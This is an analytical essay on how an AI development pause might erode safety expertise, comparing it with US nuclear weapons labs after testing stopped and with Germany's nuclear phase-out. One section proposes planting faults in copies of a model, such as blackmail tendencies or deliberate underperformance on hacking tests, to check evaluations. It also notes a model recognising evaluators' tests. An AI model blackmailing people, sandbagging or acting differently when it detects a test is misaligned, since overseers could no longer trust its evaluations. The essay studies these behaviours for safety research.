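Some proposals would limit AI's role in research, which could increase the need for people. Under the AI Futures Project's proposed rule on older models, researchers in October 2026 could have used only models that finished training by about January. Their agents would presumably have completed at most 23 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks, the share that OpenAI's agents completed in March. People would have had to finish roughly another quarter of those tasks.

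In a survey in OpenAI's November report, the median researcher said they would give up 40 per cent of their team's headcount to keep frontier coding agents. Taken literally, that answer means six people with the agents are as useful as ten without them. If the same were true of the 373 safety staff in Olson's count, their companies would need about 250 more people to replace the agents. The question was hypothetical and most of those who answered it probably don't work on safety, so the real number could be very different.

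The companies could not hire that many qualified people quickly, and would more likely use older models instead. OpenAI's researchers did something similar in August, when the company tightened security around Astra. In the training work that OpenAI analysed, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent in the following week, but a rise in computing power for other models offset about 85 per cent of that drop.

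A limit on AI assistance might still preserve skills better than unlimited use would. Researchers who had to find their own bugs and design their own experiments would get more practice, and newcomers would have more reason to ask colleagues for help. But safety research would go more slowly, which is a serious drawback if the pause is short. The exception for safety research that the AI Futures Project prefers would avoid that delay, but it would not give safety researchers more practice.

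### An experiment that could settle the dispute

A safety team could freeze its methods and try them on new models a year later. For example, it would store copies of its evaluations, red-team attacks, safeguards and alignment training on 1 January 2027. In January 2028 it would compare them with the methods of a second team that had worked with each new model throughout the year.

To test the evaluations, a company could secretly give 40 copies of a new model various faults, such as a tendency to blackmail people or to underperform deliberately on hacking tests. Each team would then search for the faults. If the up-to-date methods found 32 of them and the frozen ones found 30, a year without new models would have done little harm to evaluation. If the frozen methods found only 12, Belrose's fear would look justified. For alignment, the teams would train copies of the same new model and compare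 how often each copy misbehaved in situations neither team had trained it on. For security, they would compare how long the same red team took to break through the old safeguards and the new ones.

A test of frozen methods would measure only explicit knowledge. To measure the loss of tacit knowledge, a company would have to ask experienced volunteers to work only with old models for a year, then give them a new one and record how long they took to catch up with their colleagues. If they caught up in two weeks, the loss would hardly count against a pause. If they needed a year, a government would have to plan for a long period of retraining before it lifted the restriction.

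The organisers would need to keep the tests secret, because a model that had read about them in training might recognise them. Jaffe and Sherburn don't publish their tasks for this reason, and older models had an advantage in Kutasov and colleagues' experiments for the same reason. The frontier companies would also have to take part, because outsiders can't apply alignment training to a proprietary model before its developer does.

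Companies could try a smaller version now. Anthropic could take the three-million-token advice set it made with Sonnet 4, use it to train an early version of its newest model, and compare the result with its current methods. Evaluators could run 2023 tests on 2026 models, since a three-year gap would be more informative about a long restriction than a one-year gap.

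## Nuclear weapons laboratories after testing stopped

No AI company has run an experiment like that, but the United States has unintentionally run a similar one on its nuclear weapons scientists since 1992, when it stopped explosive nuclear tests but kept its weapons. Experts at the weapons laboratories have had to vouch for warheads that they can no longer fully test. AI safety staff would have a similar job during a pause, because customers would still be using existing models and somebody would have to judge whether those models were safe.

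Even before nuclear testing stopped, weapons experts also relied on other evidence. The Commission on Maintaining United States Nuclear Weapons Expertise (1999), usually called the Chiles Commission, noted that the United States had only once tried to test a ballistic missile from launch to nuclear detonation, in 1962. In most cases, experts combined the results of partial tests with other experiments, calculations and their own judgement. AI evaluators do much the same, since they can't try every possible prompt. But a nuclear test could show experts plainly that they were wrong, and they had no equally good check after testing stopped in 1992.

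The factories also stopped producing new warheads. Before that, engineers who found a defect could often replace the faulty weapons quickly. Afterwards they had to repair ageing warheads and predict which parts would fail. AI companies would face a similar change. They can now correct a model's faults in the next version, but during a pause they would have to repair the model that customers already use.

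### Why designers' skills might fade

Three years after the last test, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), the sociologists from whom Ritchie took the idea of "uninvented" weapons, argued that the laboratories could lose the ability to make nuclear weapons. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, they reasoned that tacit knowledge fades when people stop practising and disappears if they die without passing it on. Anyone who wanted to recover it would have to repeat much of the original trial and error, because the documents would not contain complete instructions. The argument depends on how much of the skill of making a bomb is tacit.

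The first evidence comes from the wartime project that built the atomic bomb. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, the future director of Los Alamos, thought that three experienced physicists and perhaps three younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. By 1945 the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff. The physics was largely known before they started. An article reprinted with light editing in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996) describes how most of them had to learn to cast explosives without cracks or bubbles, shape plutonium, and set off many detonators at almost exactly the same moment.

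The second kind of evidence comes from the spread of the bomb to other countries. None of the countries that had obtained a design built a bomb much faster than the Americans did, although they should have been able to if explicit knowledge were enough.

| Country | Start of programme to first test | Help from an earlier programme |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942–1945 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945–1949 | A detailed description of the American bomb, supplied by the spy Klaus Fuchs |
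| Britain | 1947–1952 | Scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, and a manual they compiled from memory |
| France | 1955–1960 | No known design, though some French scientists had helped produce material for the American bomb |
| China | about 1955–1964 | Soviet training and equipment, and some shredded but legible notes |

Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design team, asked for 70 people, and officials wanted to know why he needed so many. He ended up needing many times that number. The British had an even better start because more than twenty of their scientists had worked at Los Alamos, but they still could not produce an exact copy. Their explosive charges shrank unevenly in the moulds, and the team had to fill the gaps with adhesive tape. In 1944 planners expected the whole British atomic research establishment to employ fewer than 400 people, but by 1952 the programme had more than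 5,000, not counting industrial workers.

The British case is discouraging for an AI company that hopes good archives and a few veterans will let it restart frontier work after a long moratorium. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge a serious weakness in the comparison, though. Each of these countries also had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium, and some had less money or were in less of a hurry. So the years in the table don't measure how long it took to relearn bomb design.

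America's second weapons laboratory, Livermore, did not have that problem. It opened in 1952 and had access to the national stock of bomb material and Los Alamos's documents. Its first two bombs barely exploded, its first hydrogen bomb produced less than a tenth of the expected energy, and it had no successful test until March 1955. It failed partly because it deliberately tried new designs instead of copying those of Los Alamos. The failures still show that talented physicists with the right documents could take more than two years to become competent designers.

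### What the designers said about their work

MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of the weapons laboratories. By then designers had computer programs of up to a million lines that simulated a nuclear explosion. One interviewee estimated that these programs explained 95 per cent of the physics at best and sometimes only 50 per cent. Designers considered a prediction pretty good if the energy released was within 25 per cent of the predicted figure. They had to learn which parts of a program to trust by comparing its predictions with test results for years, under the supervision of senior colleagues.

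A new designer took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One designer tried to put what designers knew into a classified textbook and found it impossible. Interviewees estimated that the whole country had about 50 to 70 good designers in the late 1980s. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Mackenzie and Spinardi's 1995 newspaper summary of the research, put the pool at no more than a few dozen and shrinking fast. An AI company's alignment team can be about as small.

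The designers had a reason to exaggerate the importance of tacit knowledge, since a permanent test ban would threaten their work and they could argue against it by saying they needed tests. But the minority who supported a ban also thought that tacit knowledge mattered, as did the laboratories' computing specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs as adequate. However, the designers had worked mostly on compact, highly refined weapons, and a cruder bomb might require much less judgement.

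MacKenzie and Spinardi thought the tacit knowledge might vanish if design and production stopped for about two generations. Like Ritchie, they did not think this would make a new bomb impossible. People would still know that one could work, and experts in conventional explosives would preserve some of the skills. An AI moratorium of a few years would be much too short to cause such a loss, even if AI skills turned out to be equally tacit, so the prediction is relevant mainly to a treaty lasting decades.

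### The moratorium of 1958

The voluntary three-year halt to nuclear testing that began in 1958 is a better precedent for a short AI pause. Older staff told MacKenzie and Spinardi that designers came to use and trust computer programs more during those years. Some senior people left towards the end, and the younger ones who remained were especially inclined to believe the calculations. One interviewee recalled that people had begun "to lose touch with reality".

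Weapons designers lost confidence in their calculations when testing resumed. They had calculated how the decay of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen used in many weapons, would affect an explosion. An underground test showed that they had severely underestimated the effect, which cast doubt on many of the weapons in the arsenal.

The moratorium removed the means of discovering that mistake and made people surer that their programs were right, though it may not have caused the mistake, which designers could have made in any year. Belrose predicted similar overconfidence among AI researchers during a pause. The historical evidence is thin, since it consists largely of a few people's recollections some thirty years later, and the computers of 1958 were primitive. The speed of the change is still worrying, because some of the AI pauses now under discussion would also last about three years.

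AI evaluators would have a great advantage over the weapons designers because they could run an existing model as often as they liked, with any prompt, without destroying it or breaking a treaty. Outside evaluators could do this even under the rule that gives every chip to customers. Evaluators would therefore have a good chance of finding their mistakes about existing models during the pause. They could not check their predictions about the next generation until somebody trained it, and overconfidence in those predictions could do the most harm.

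Twenty-two current and retired members of Los Alamos discussed the laboratory's future at a meeting in 1993. Some worried about who would certify weapons once testing had ended. One expected that plenty of people would be willing to certify untested weapons, especially if the weapons were their own designs or if somebody in Washington wanted a favourable answer. A company that wants to resume AI development could put its safety staff under similar pressure, which is a good argument for giving the decision to assessors who don't work for the company.

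### Skills that the laboratories lost and gained

Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, responded to the prediction in 2007, arguing that knowledge of nuclear weapons was spread across many specialties rather than held only by a few dozen designers. The laboratory had lost some of that knowledge, but new practices had also created new skill. For example, designers and engineers had to relearn how to work together after testing ended.

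Sims was writing about his own employer, but the Chiles Commission, which reported to Congress, had already described a similarly uneven pattern. Designers could no longer prove their competence at the end of training with a successful nuclear test. Weapons engineers missed the tests less than they missed having new weapons to put together. Factory technicians got little practice at some techniques, because some warhead parts fail so seldom that a technician might need a particular technique only once in many years.

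Los Alamos and Livermore also had to change how they worked together. They had been fierce competitors, each responsible for its own designs, and a test could settle whether a design worked. Without tests, each laboratory had to check the other's calculations. By 1999 they cooperated more than before, but the commission found that they still had trouble sharing information about their weapons. Safety teams at rival AI companies could check one another's work in the same way during a pause. Companies that compete for customers will probably need some outside pressure to do this, since two laboratories with the same owner and the same secrets still found it hard after seven years.

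### The cost of keeping experts in practice

A stewardship programme pays experts to practise their skills on existing systems after people stop building new ones. The best-known example is the American government's Stockpile Stewardship Program, set up in the 1990s. Its staff examine ageing warheads for deterioration, replace worn parts, and study the physics through supercomputer simulations and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. The aim is to keep the weapons safe and reliable and to preserve the ability to design new ones.

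The government planned to spend about $4.5 billion a year on the programme for ten years, according to the Chiles Commission. That is 450 times what the American AI testing centre receives, even before allowing for inflation. Much of the money had little to do with preserving knowledge, because the programme also maintained thousands of weapons and ran three laboratories, four factories and a test site. The commission sent a questionnaire to 10,700 people who worked on the programme, so the workforce was at least that large.

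Joseph Masco, an anthropologist who studied Los Alamos, described the programme's original purpose as "a kind of technological cryogenics", in a passage quoted by Foreign Policy In Focus. The idea was to preserve the bombs and their makers' knowledge as they were in 1992 for use in an emergency, but both the bombs and their makers kept ageing.

In 1999 more than 34 per cent of the nuclear weapons workforce was over 50, compared with slightly over 20 per cent of scientists and engineers nationally. Among the designers at Los Alamos and Livermore, more than 60 per cent were between 50 and 65. If a laboratory has 50 designers and 30 will retire over the next fifteen years, it has to replace two a year. If training takes ten years, it needs about 20 trainees at any time, and training has to start while enough senior designers remain to teach them.

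Los Alamos hired about 115 scientists and engineers for its weapons divisions between 1993 and 1996, while more than 400 left. Y-12, a factory in Tennessee, hired only 60 people for weapons work in the same period and lost more than 1,200. Managers had reduced staff in the usual way, by hiring few people and offering older employees money to retire early. This avoided some dismissals, but it left few young people to learn from those who remained.

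The end of testing was only partly responsible for the loss of expertise. The Cold War had also ended, and the government was cutting the whole weapons complex, whose workforce had shrunk by about 23 per cent since 1993. A test ban with steady recruitment might have done much less damage. An AI company could make the same mistake during a pause if it stopped hiring but kept its current experts. Its safety team would seem well staffed for several years, and the shortage would appear only when those experts left.

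Recruitment was difficult even after the laboratories started hiring again. Recruiters had stopped visiting campuses, so engineering students had barely heard of the laboratories, and those who had did not expect challenging design work. The Chiles Commission spoke to more than 1,000 employees, many of whom doubted that the government would stay committed to nuclear weapons or that their own workplace would survive. These doubts contributed to the image of a "sunset industry", even though the government planned to spend $4.5 billion a year and the president had called the stockpile a supreme national interest. AI students may be just as sceptical of a promise that safety jobs will outlast a moratorium.

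The commission did not think the programme was in crisis, and later assessments disagree about whether things improved. The Panel to Assess the Reliability, Safety, and Security of the stockpile (2001) told the Senate of "deep morale and personnel problems". But in *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2005), the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, judged that the laboratories and factories were generally effective at recruiting and keeping people with critical skills. A later task force, again under Chiles, still recommended an exchange programme to keep the remaining talent in the field, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

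Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who had studied weapons scientists since the 1980s, thought that by 2011 morale at Los Alamos was the worst in its history. He blamed government policy and poor management, according to *Structure, not scientists to blame for Los Alamos failings* (2011). If he was right, the laboratory could have avoided much of the trouble without resuming nuclear tests.

The quality of the experts' remaining judgement is harder to assess. James Schlesinger, a former defence and energy secretary, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Decline of the Nuclear Stockpile* that laboratory directors had reported a slow decline in confidence since 1992 because the weapons were ageing. He thought stewardship might begin to stop the decline around 2010. Schlesinger had opposed the treaty banning tests, so he was not a neutral observer. But neither he nor his opponents could cite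 a test result, and experts who have lost some of their judgement may not notice the loss.

### Relearning how to make Fogbank

The best-documented loss of skill concerns a material code-named Fogbank, which is used in the W76 warheads on the US Navy's submarine-launched Trident missiles. Factories had made Fogbank in the 1980s. When the government decided to refurbish the warheads and needed a new supply, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the weapons complex, no longer knew how to make it. The agency had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who understood it had retired or left, according to GAO findings quoted by Fox News.

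The agency had recognised the danger. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), it planned to build a new factory early, practise in an existing pilot plant during construction, and consider developing a substitute. But the new factory opened about a year late, and the agency didn't use the pilot plant as intended, so it missed chances to improve the process before full production. It spent $69 million addressing the problems, and the first refurbished warhead was ready in September 2008, a year behind schedule.

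Some commentators saw the delay as proof that expertise was disappearing as the Cold War generation retired. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a group that favours reducing nuclear arsenals, replied that GAO's findings showed terrible management, not a lack of technical skill.

Both explanations are probably correct. The agency acknowledged that it had lacked the knowledge, and it would hardly have needed such an elaborate plan if it had had experienced staff. Better managers could still have carried out the plan and might have avoided most of the delay. Fogbank was a fairly modest failure compared with the earlier refurbishment of another warhead, the W87, which ran about two years late and more than $300 million over its expected cost. Auditors attributed many of those problems to poor management too.

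The agency also recovered from this failure. In answers published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, it said it had solved all the problems and that the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old. Its engineers had samples of the original material, a working pilot plant, and help from across the weapons complex and private industry. People who had to relearn an alignment method after a moratorium might have the trained model and some of the code. But they could find it harder to know when they had succeeded, because comparing a new batch of material with an old one is easier than establishing that a new model is honest.

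Fogbank also shows that a stewardship programme can preserve some skills while losing others. The United States had spent billions of dollars on physicists and their computers, but nobody had been making Fogbank. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Weapons Production Capability Issues* noted that people understood that maintaining warheads required research, but not that it also required production. An AI stewardship programme could easily favour publishable research over routine skills such as running large training jobs, which alignment researchers would need as soon as a moratorium ended.

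The refurbishment of the B61 bomb also went wrong, because engineers planned to reuse an existing material that tests then showed would not meet the requirements. They spent an extra $11 million trying to develop an alternative but could not produce it. They avoided a long delay only because the government relaxed some requirements, cut the number of bombs, and retired others from which they could take the original material. GAO found that the agency refurbished less than a third of the planned number, at almost twice the cost per bomb.

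The agency still had to restart idle production long after the Fogbank affair. In July 2020, 28 years after the last test, GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2020) listed re-establishing dormant production capabilities among the risks to the W80-4, another warhead the agency was refurbishing. The agency was managing such risks with a classified database and other tools, so it had evidently learned to look for lost skills in advance.

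### Differences from an AI pause

The weapons laboratories had a single customer, the government, which needed people to look after its warheads for as long as it had any. Most AI safety staff depend on companies, donors or small public bodies, which could spend their money on something else during a pause. The American experience therefore suggests what a restriction might do to expertise when funding is unusually generous. Without that funding, AI safety teams could lose people much faster.

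The laboratories also had less competition for their most specialised staff. Few other employers needed hydrogen bomb designers, and secrecy rules made it hard for designers to use their knowledge elsewhere. The laboratories had much more trouble competing for computing specialists, whose skills were in demand everywhere. The Chiles Commission found that the average starting salary for computer science graduates had risen by 12 per cent in 1998, and that government contracts prevented the laboratories from matching private companies' offers. AI safety researchers are more like the computing specialists than the bomb designers, since most of them could find well-paid work in software within weeks.

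Nuclear weapons were changing relatively little by the time testing stopped. A physicist who joined Los Alamos in 2005 had to understand much the same warheads as one who had joined in 1990, and could still learn from old test results. An AI safety researcher who spent ten years looking after the models of 2026 might understand them extremely well but be poorly prepared for the next models. The Stockpile Stewardship Program is therefore better evidence that experts can maintain old systems through a long halt than that they would be ready for new ones.

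The American government wanted its experts ready in case it had to resume testing or design a new weapon. But in 1999 the Chiles Commission found no systematic plan for reaching trained people who had left weapons work, even those who had only moved to another job at the same site. Some factories and laboratories could call on retired staff, but nobody kept former employees informed about the weapons they might have to work on again.

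## Safety skills in countries that phased out nuclear power

Germany had a harder task than the United States, which kept paying its weapons scientists because it wanted to keep the weapons. Germany decided to close its nuclear power stations for good but still needed people who could tell whether a reactor was safe. A long AI moratorium would create a similar need, because a government that had stopped frontier development would still want experts to judge old models at home and new ones abroad. The difficulty is getting people to train for work in an industry that the law is shutting down.

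### Twelve years' notice

In 2002, Germany passed a law that banned new nuclear power stations and limited how much electricity the existing ones could still produce. In 2010 a new government let them run longer, but it reversed that decision after the Fukushima accident in March 2011. The law that followed took effect on 6 August 2011, according to a federal government report on nuclear safety (Bundesregierung, 2025). Eight of the 17 reactors lost the right to operate, and the other nine had to close in stages by the end of 2022. During the energy crisis of 2022, parliament let the last three run until 15 April 2023, using only the fuel they already had.

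People in the industry therefore had almost twelve years to prepare. An engineer who was 53 in 2011 could work at one of the last three plants until age 65. A 20-year-old student could see that jobs running German power reactors would disappear before they turned 32.

### Work that outlasted the reactors

In its 2020 analysis of the skills it would need, *Bedarfsanalyse für die Sicherheit kerntechnischer Einrichtungen*, Germany's environment ministry (BMU) expected dismantling to last until about 2045. In mid-2025, 33 reactors, including experimental ones, were being decommissioned, and Germany had finished decommissioning only three others. It also has to store the waste and is still looking for a permanent site for the most radioactive part. No law sets a closing date for the research reactors or the plants that supply nuclear fuel.

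This work provides jobs, but it requires different skills. The ministry expected to need less expertise in running reactors and more in dismantling them and protecting nuclear sites from sabotage. Once the fuel has left a plant, its staff need to know more about radiation protection and waste than about nuclear engineering. The operators kept many of the people who had run the plants, because their knowledge of the buildings and pipes made dismantling safer and more efficient. The operators could afford to keep them because they had set money aside for dismantling while the plants were still earning.

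Dismantling a reactor gives people little practice in predicting how a running one would behave in an accident. Germany needs that skill mainly because of its neighbours. In *Entwicklungen und Bedarfe der Reaktorsicherheit*, a white paper from German research institutes, universities and companies, Reinecke, Mull and colleagues (2025) noted that France planned eight new reactors and that Poland was preparing to build its first. If one of these reactors had a serious accident, German authorities would want their own forecast of where the radioactive material would go to help them decide whom to protect.

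Germany also wants a say in how safe those reactors are. The parties that formed the government in 2018 agreed that taking part in discussions of reactor safety requires expertise, and they promised a plan for keeping the necessary experts. A country that paused AI alone would have much the same interest in models built elsewhere, because those models could still affect its people.

### Regulators and their advisers

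In 2025 the part of Germany's environment ministry mainly responsible for reactor safety had about 40 staff, including some 25 with a scientific or technical background. About 35 people at the federal office for nuclear waste safety worked on related tasks. The states do most of the day-to-day supervision. According to the federal government's 2025 report, licensing and supervising one plant takes 30 to 40 people a year, including outside specialists. At that rate, the 17 reactors Germany had in early 2011 would have required 510 to 680 people, and the last three 90 to 120. The actual drop was smaller because inspectors also had to supervise the plants that had closed.

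Few well-trained staff had left for other jobs, but many experienced regulators had already retired or soon would. The authorities could often replace them only with people who knew nothing about nuclear technology, and a newcomer needs three years to learn the job fully. If ten of the ministry's 25 technical staff retired over five years, it would have to hire two a year, and about six of the 25 would be in training at any time.

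Regulators had hired people without nuclear training before, and courses and experienced colleagues had made up for it. The BMU analysis noted that after the closures, newcomers could no longer gain experience on the job in every area of nuclear technology. Simulator practice was also ending. The operating crews had trained on full-scale copies of their own control rooms at a school in Essen, and federal regulators attended simulator courses until mid-2024.

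The authorities also depend on outside specialists. The best known work at GRS, a non-profit technical safety organisation that analyses faults at German and foreign reactors for the ministry. When a fault abroad could also occur in Germany, GRS writes a warning with recommendations, and every operator who receives it has to respond. GRS also holds seminars for the regulators' younger staff. Fewer German plants need the warnings now, but Germany needs the same practice in analysing foreign faults to judge its neighbours' reactors.

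The states rely mostly on the TÜV companies, private inspection firms whose long-term contracts usually oblige them to keep qualified people available. Some TÜV companies, and the reactor builder Framatome, have responded to the shrinking market at home by doing more work abroad, where their engineers still see running reactors. This work also keeps nuclear jobs in Germany. These firms may preserve more practical skill than the ministry, but only as long as foreign customers pay for it.

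### Universities

Universities had the most trouble. In a 2024 interview with the nuclear trade journal atw (*Interview mit Dr. Thomas Walter Tromm*), the head of the nuclear safety programme at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology said it was very hard to keep courses attractive when much of the public and many politicians distrusted the technology. He said this had led universities to close more professorships over the previous 20 years.

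The decline was uneven. In the 2000s, while the first phase-out law was in force, an alliance of research centres, universities and industry got professorships refilled or created at seven universities. The revival did not last everywhere. KernD, the nuclear industry's association, complained of gaps in subjects such as neutronics, the study of how neutrons behave in a reactor. It warned that universities could no longer be relied on to train enough experts in the medium term.

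Germany continued to fund research. Its environment ministry has about €65 million a year for research on nuclear safety and radiation protection, somewhat less than the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute, and other federal money supports the large research centres. But most of the funding universities receive is tied to projects. The German Chemical Society (GDCh, 2026) pointed out that such funding pays for doctorates but creates few permanent posts. A professor can therefore train a specialist in reactor chemistry for four years and then have no job to offer. AI safety grants that pay only for fellowships and doctorates would have the same weakness during a long moratorium.

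### The government's plan

The cabinet adopted its plan for keeping nuclear safety skills on 26 August 2020, more than two years before the last reactors were due to close. The Bundesregierung (2020) gave the reasons described above: dismantling, waste, and influence over reactors abroad. It already saw a shortage of skilled workers, and the occupations it listed as needed ranged from welders and mining technicians to reactor physicists and lawyers.

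The plan has 32 recommendations in six areas: education, further training, research, the preservation of knowledge, international work and career prospects. Some are practical, such as letting students write their theses with regulators or companies. Others concern the profession's image, since young people choose a career partly by how others regard it. The government wanted campaigns to explain why the country still needed nuclear experts after deciding to give up nuclear power.

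It also recognised that the operators would not preserve their knowledge indefinitely, because they would need it only until they had dismantled their plants. It wanted the operators to record how they had done things, and experienced staff to explain the reasons to their successors, for example by working alongside them for a time.

The plan had two serious weaknesses. The ministries had to pay for it from their existing budgets, and many of its recommendations concerned decisions that the federal government could not make. Universities, for example, are the responsibility of the states, so the plan could only recommend keeping professorships.

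The government did act on parts of it. In 2023 it set up two networks to coordinate training, one for nuclear safety and one for radiation protection, and it has funded doctoral posts and groups led by young researchers. Regulators and their advisers also share an online library of more than 130,000 documents. Such a library preserves explicit knowledge well, but newcomers still need someone to tell them which documents matter.

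Foreign experts gave the plan mixed reviews. In March 2023, Germany's partners in the international convention on nuclear safety told it to establish a long-term plan for its expertise, which suggests they thought it lacked an adequate one. Seven months later, a review team organised by the International Atomic Energy Agency listed the new national skills strategy among Germany's achievements. The reviewers also found that Germany had fulfilled all six of their 2019 recommendations. But they were assessing the regulatory system, so their approval does not mean that universities were training enough people.

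The 2020 plan called for a review of its results by August 2025. That same month, Reinecke and colleagues wrote that resources in nuclear engineering had shrunk so far that Germany was increasingly losing whole fields of expertise. In February 2026 the environment ministry's three advisory commissions, on radiation protection (SSK), reactor safety (RSK) and waste (ESK), made their first joint appeal, *Kompetenzen für Sicherheit und Fortschritt*. They warned that Germany had been on the way to losing these skills for years, and asked politicians to carry out the 2020 plan consistently and for the long term.

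Many of these people work at institutes that would receive the money they were asking for. Their warnings are also old. A commission of nuclear experts appointed by three German states published a statement on maintaining competence 19 years before the last reactor closed (ILK 2004). Either the loss has been very slow, or the early warnings prompted enough action to delay it. The refilled professorships suggest the second explanation.

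It is hard to tell how bad the loss is, because the plan, the white paper and the appeal all lack counts of students or professors over time. A government planning an AI restriction could avoid this mistake by counting its experts before it starts. If it had only guesses like those in the 2025 list of AI safety staff, it could not tell five years later whether its own plan had worked.

### Whether the reactors became less safe

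Staff who know their plant will close might lose interest or leave early. From 2011 the state authorities paid closer attention to what operators were doing to prevent this. Operators must report any event that matters even slightly for safety and rate it on an international scale from 0 (no safety significance) to 7 (a disaster like Chernobyl). The table shows the totals of reported events from the German federal government's 2025 report alongside the number of reactors still producing power.

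| Year | Reactors producing power on 1 January | Reported events | Events rated above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 9 | 60 | 0 |
| 2016 | 8 | 70 | 1 |
| 2017 | 8 | 53 | 0 |
| 2018 | 7 | 76 | 0 |
| 2019 | 7 | 50 | 1 |
| 2020 | 6 | 63 | 0 |
| 2021 | 6 | 39 | 0 |
| 2022 | 3 | 43 | 0 |
| 2023 | 3 | 36 | 0 |
| 2024 | 0 | 29 | 0 |

The average number of reported events fell from 62 a year in the first five years to 42 in the next five. Only two events were rated above 0, and both were rated 1. The figures show no sign that safety got worse as the final shutdown approached. The fall may not mean that safety improved, though, because fewer reactors were running. Dividing the events by the number of running reactors would be misleading, because closed plants also report events, including 29 in 2024.

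These figures are good evidence that an industry can operate safely until its last day if staff have long notice and secure work afterwards. They provide little information about the skill Germany is most worried about losing, because no German plant would report an event if German experts became worse at judging a new French reactor. A mistaken judgement might be discovered only after an accident, or never. AI evaluators have the same problem when a model recognises their tests, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

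### The same decline without a phase-out

Nuclear education was also declining in countries that were keeping their reactors, so phase-outs don't explain all of the decline. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Education and Training* (2000) surveyed almost 200 organisations in 16 countries. It found that most countries had "fewer comprehensive, high-quality nuclear technology programmes at universities than before", as quoted by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

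The IAEA's *Prospects and Problems Nuclear Education Trends in Selected Countries* does not list Germany among the 16 countries. It lists Italy, which had already closed its reactors, along with Sweden and Belgium. But it also lists France, Japan, South Korea, Britain and the United States, none of which was phasing out nuclear power. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, reported that expertise was declining sharply in several countries that depended on large nuclear industries. Professors were getting older, and students were losing interest in science and technology generally.

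German universities have had that last problem too. Jörg Starflinger, who runs the nuclear institute at the University of Stuttgart, still gets asked whether Germany needs professors of nuclear engineering now that its reactors have closed, and always answers yes. But atw (2023) reported in its profile of the institute that student numbers were falling across all of engineering. If, for example, nuclear engineering lost 40 per cent of its students over a decade while mechanical engineering lost 25 per cent, the phase-out could explain at most about 15 of the 40 percentage points.

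In Britain, steady overall numbers hid a decline in specialist nuclear education. After the 2000 study, the number of postgraduates who learned anything about nuclear subjects stayed at around 320 a year, and the number of courses with some nuclear content rose from 21 to 23. But Nuclear Engineering International's *A poor state of health* reports that fewer students took courses devoted entirely to nuclear subjects. *Young nuclear engineers an endangered species*, in the same magazine, reports that people at the British launch of the study's findings blamed low pay and student debt, among other things. A similar loss could go unnoticed in AI safety if companies kept the same number of safety staff but replaced alignment researchers with policy officers.

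The countries that kept nuclear power are an imperfect comparison, because several had stopped building. No American company had ordered a new reactor since 1978, and Britain's newest had opened in 1995. Students there could expect to look after old plants but not to design new ones, which may have put them off the field almost as much as a phase-out would have. Most of the proposed AI restrictions would also leave existing models in use, so in that respect a moratorium would be more like Britain in 2000 than Germany in 2023.

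### Faster, slower and abandoned phase-outs

Other countries closed their reactors on very different timetables, or decided not to after all.

| Country | Decision | What happened to the reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | Referendum in 1987, after Chernobyl | The last ones closed in 1990 |
| Sweden | Referendum in 1980; parliament aimed to close them all by 2010 | Two closed under the policy, in 1999 and 2005. Parliament dropped the phase-out in 2010, and six are still running |
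| Belgium | Law of 2003 | Five of seven closed between 2022 and 2025. Parliament repealed the phase-out in May 2025, and two may run until 2035 |
| Switzerland | Referendum in 2017 banned new plants but set no closing date | Four are still running |

Italy gave its nuclear staff about three years' notice, a quarter of what German staff had, so its experts could not simply work at the plants until they retired. Many must have changed field or moved abroad, though some stayed to deal with the waste, for which Italy still has no permanent site. Of the four countries' phase-outs, Italy's is the most like a sudden AI moratorium, but AI staff would get far less than three years' notice under a temporary pause brought in as a stopgap.

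Sweden kept much of its expertise because it didn't carry out its decision to phase out nuclear power. For thirty years its engineers worked in an industry that was officially going to close, but most of the reactors kept running and needed them. By 2025 the country intended to build new ones. The Swedish government's inquiries website has a memo about Germany's plan, *Tysklands kompetensförsörjningskoncept*, so Sweden has evidently taken an interest in how Germany is trying to keep its nuclear experts after closing its industry.

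Belgium reversed its phase-out when most of its reactors had closed or were about to. It still had crews for the two it wanted to keep, but it will need far more people if it builds the new reactors it is considering. Every country in the table except Italy either abandoned its phase-out or never set a date, and even Italy's government has started preparing a return to nuclear power. Taiwan closed its last reactor only in May 2025, so it is too early to say much about its experts. These reversals strengthen the objection to letting alignment skills lapse under an AI ban proposed as permanent.

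Switzerland's policy is the closest to an AI halt in which companies keep serving customers with existing models. Its nuclear industry also had trouble attracting young people. Nuklearforum Schweiz's *Lehre, Forschung und Nachwuchs in der Schweizer Kernenergie* (2019), a dossier from an industry group, recommended telling the public clearly that the plants would run for a long time, and pointed out that the regulator and the waste organisations would need highly qualified people for decades after the plants closed. If students avoid an industry whose plants have no closing date, keeping existing AI models in use may not be enough to reassure AI students either.

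### How an AI moratorium would differ

AI staff would have much less notice than Germany's nuclear engineers had. To give as much notice as Germany did, an AI phase-out taking effect in December 2026 would have had to become law around the beginning of 2015. That was more than two years before researchers invented the transformer, so no government could have written such a law sensibly. An AI restriction is likely to take effect within months, leaving companies little time to match retirements with training or to offer people new roles before their old ones ended. The German record is therefore little help in estimating how many safety staff would leave after a sudden halt.

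The slow pace of reactor technology also helped Germany. A few types of reactor dominated for decades, and in 2025 German experts still knew them well and had computer programs that could simulate accidents in them. According to Reinecke and colleagues, German experts have little information or experimental data about newer designs, some of which are cooled by molten salt or liquid metal instead of water, and have not yet adapted and tested their programs for them. Countries have been developing such designs for many years, so German experts have had time to catch up, provided they get funding. AI evaluators in a country that paused alone could find their tests out of date after a single new generation of foreign models.

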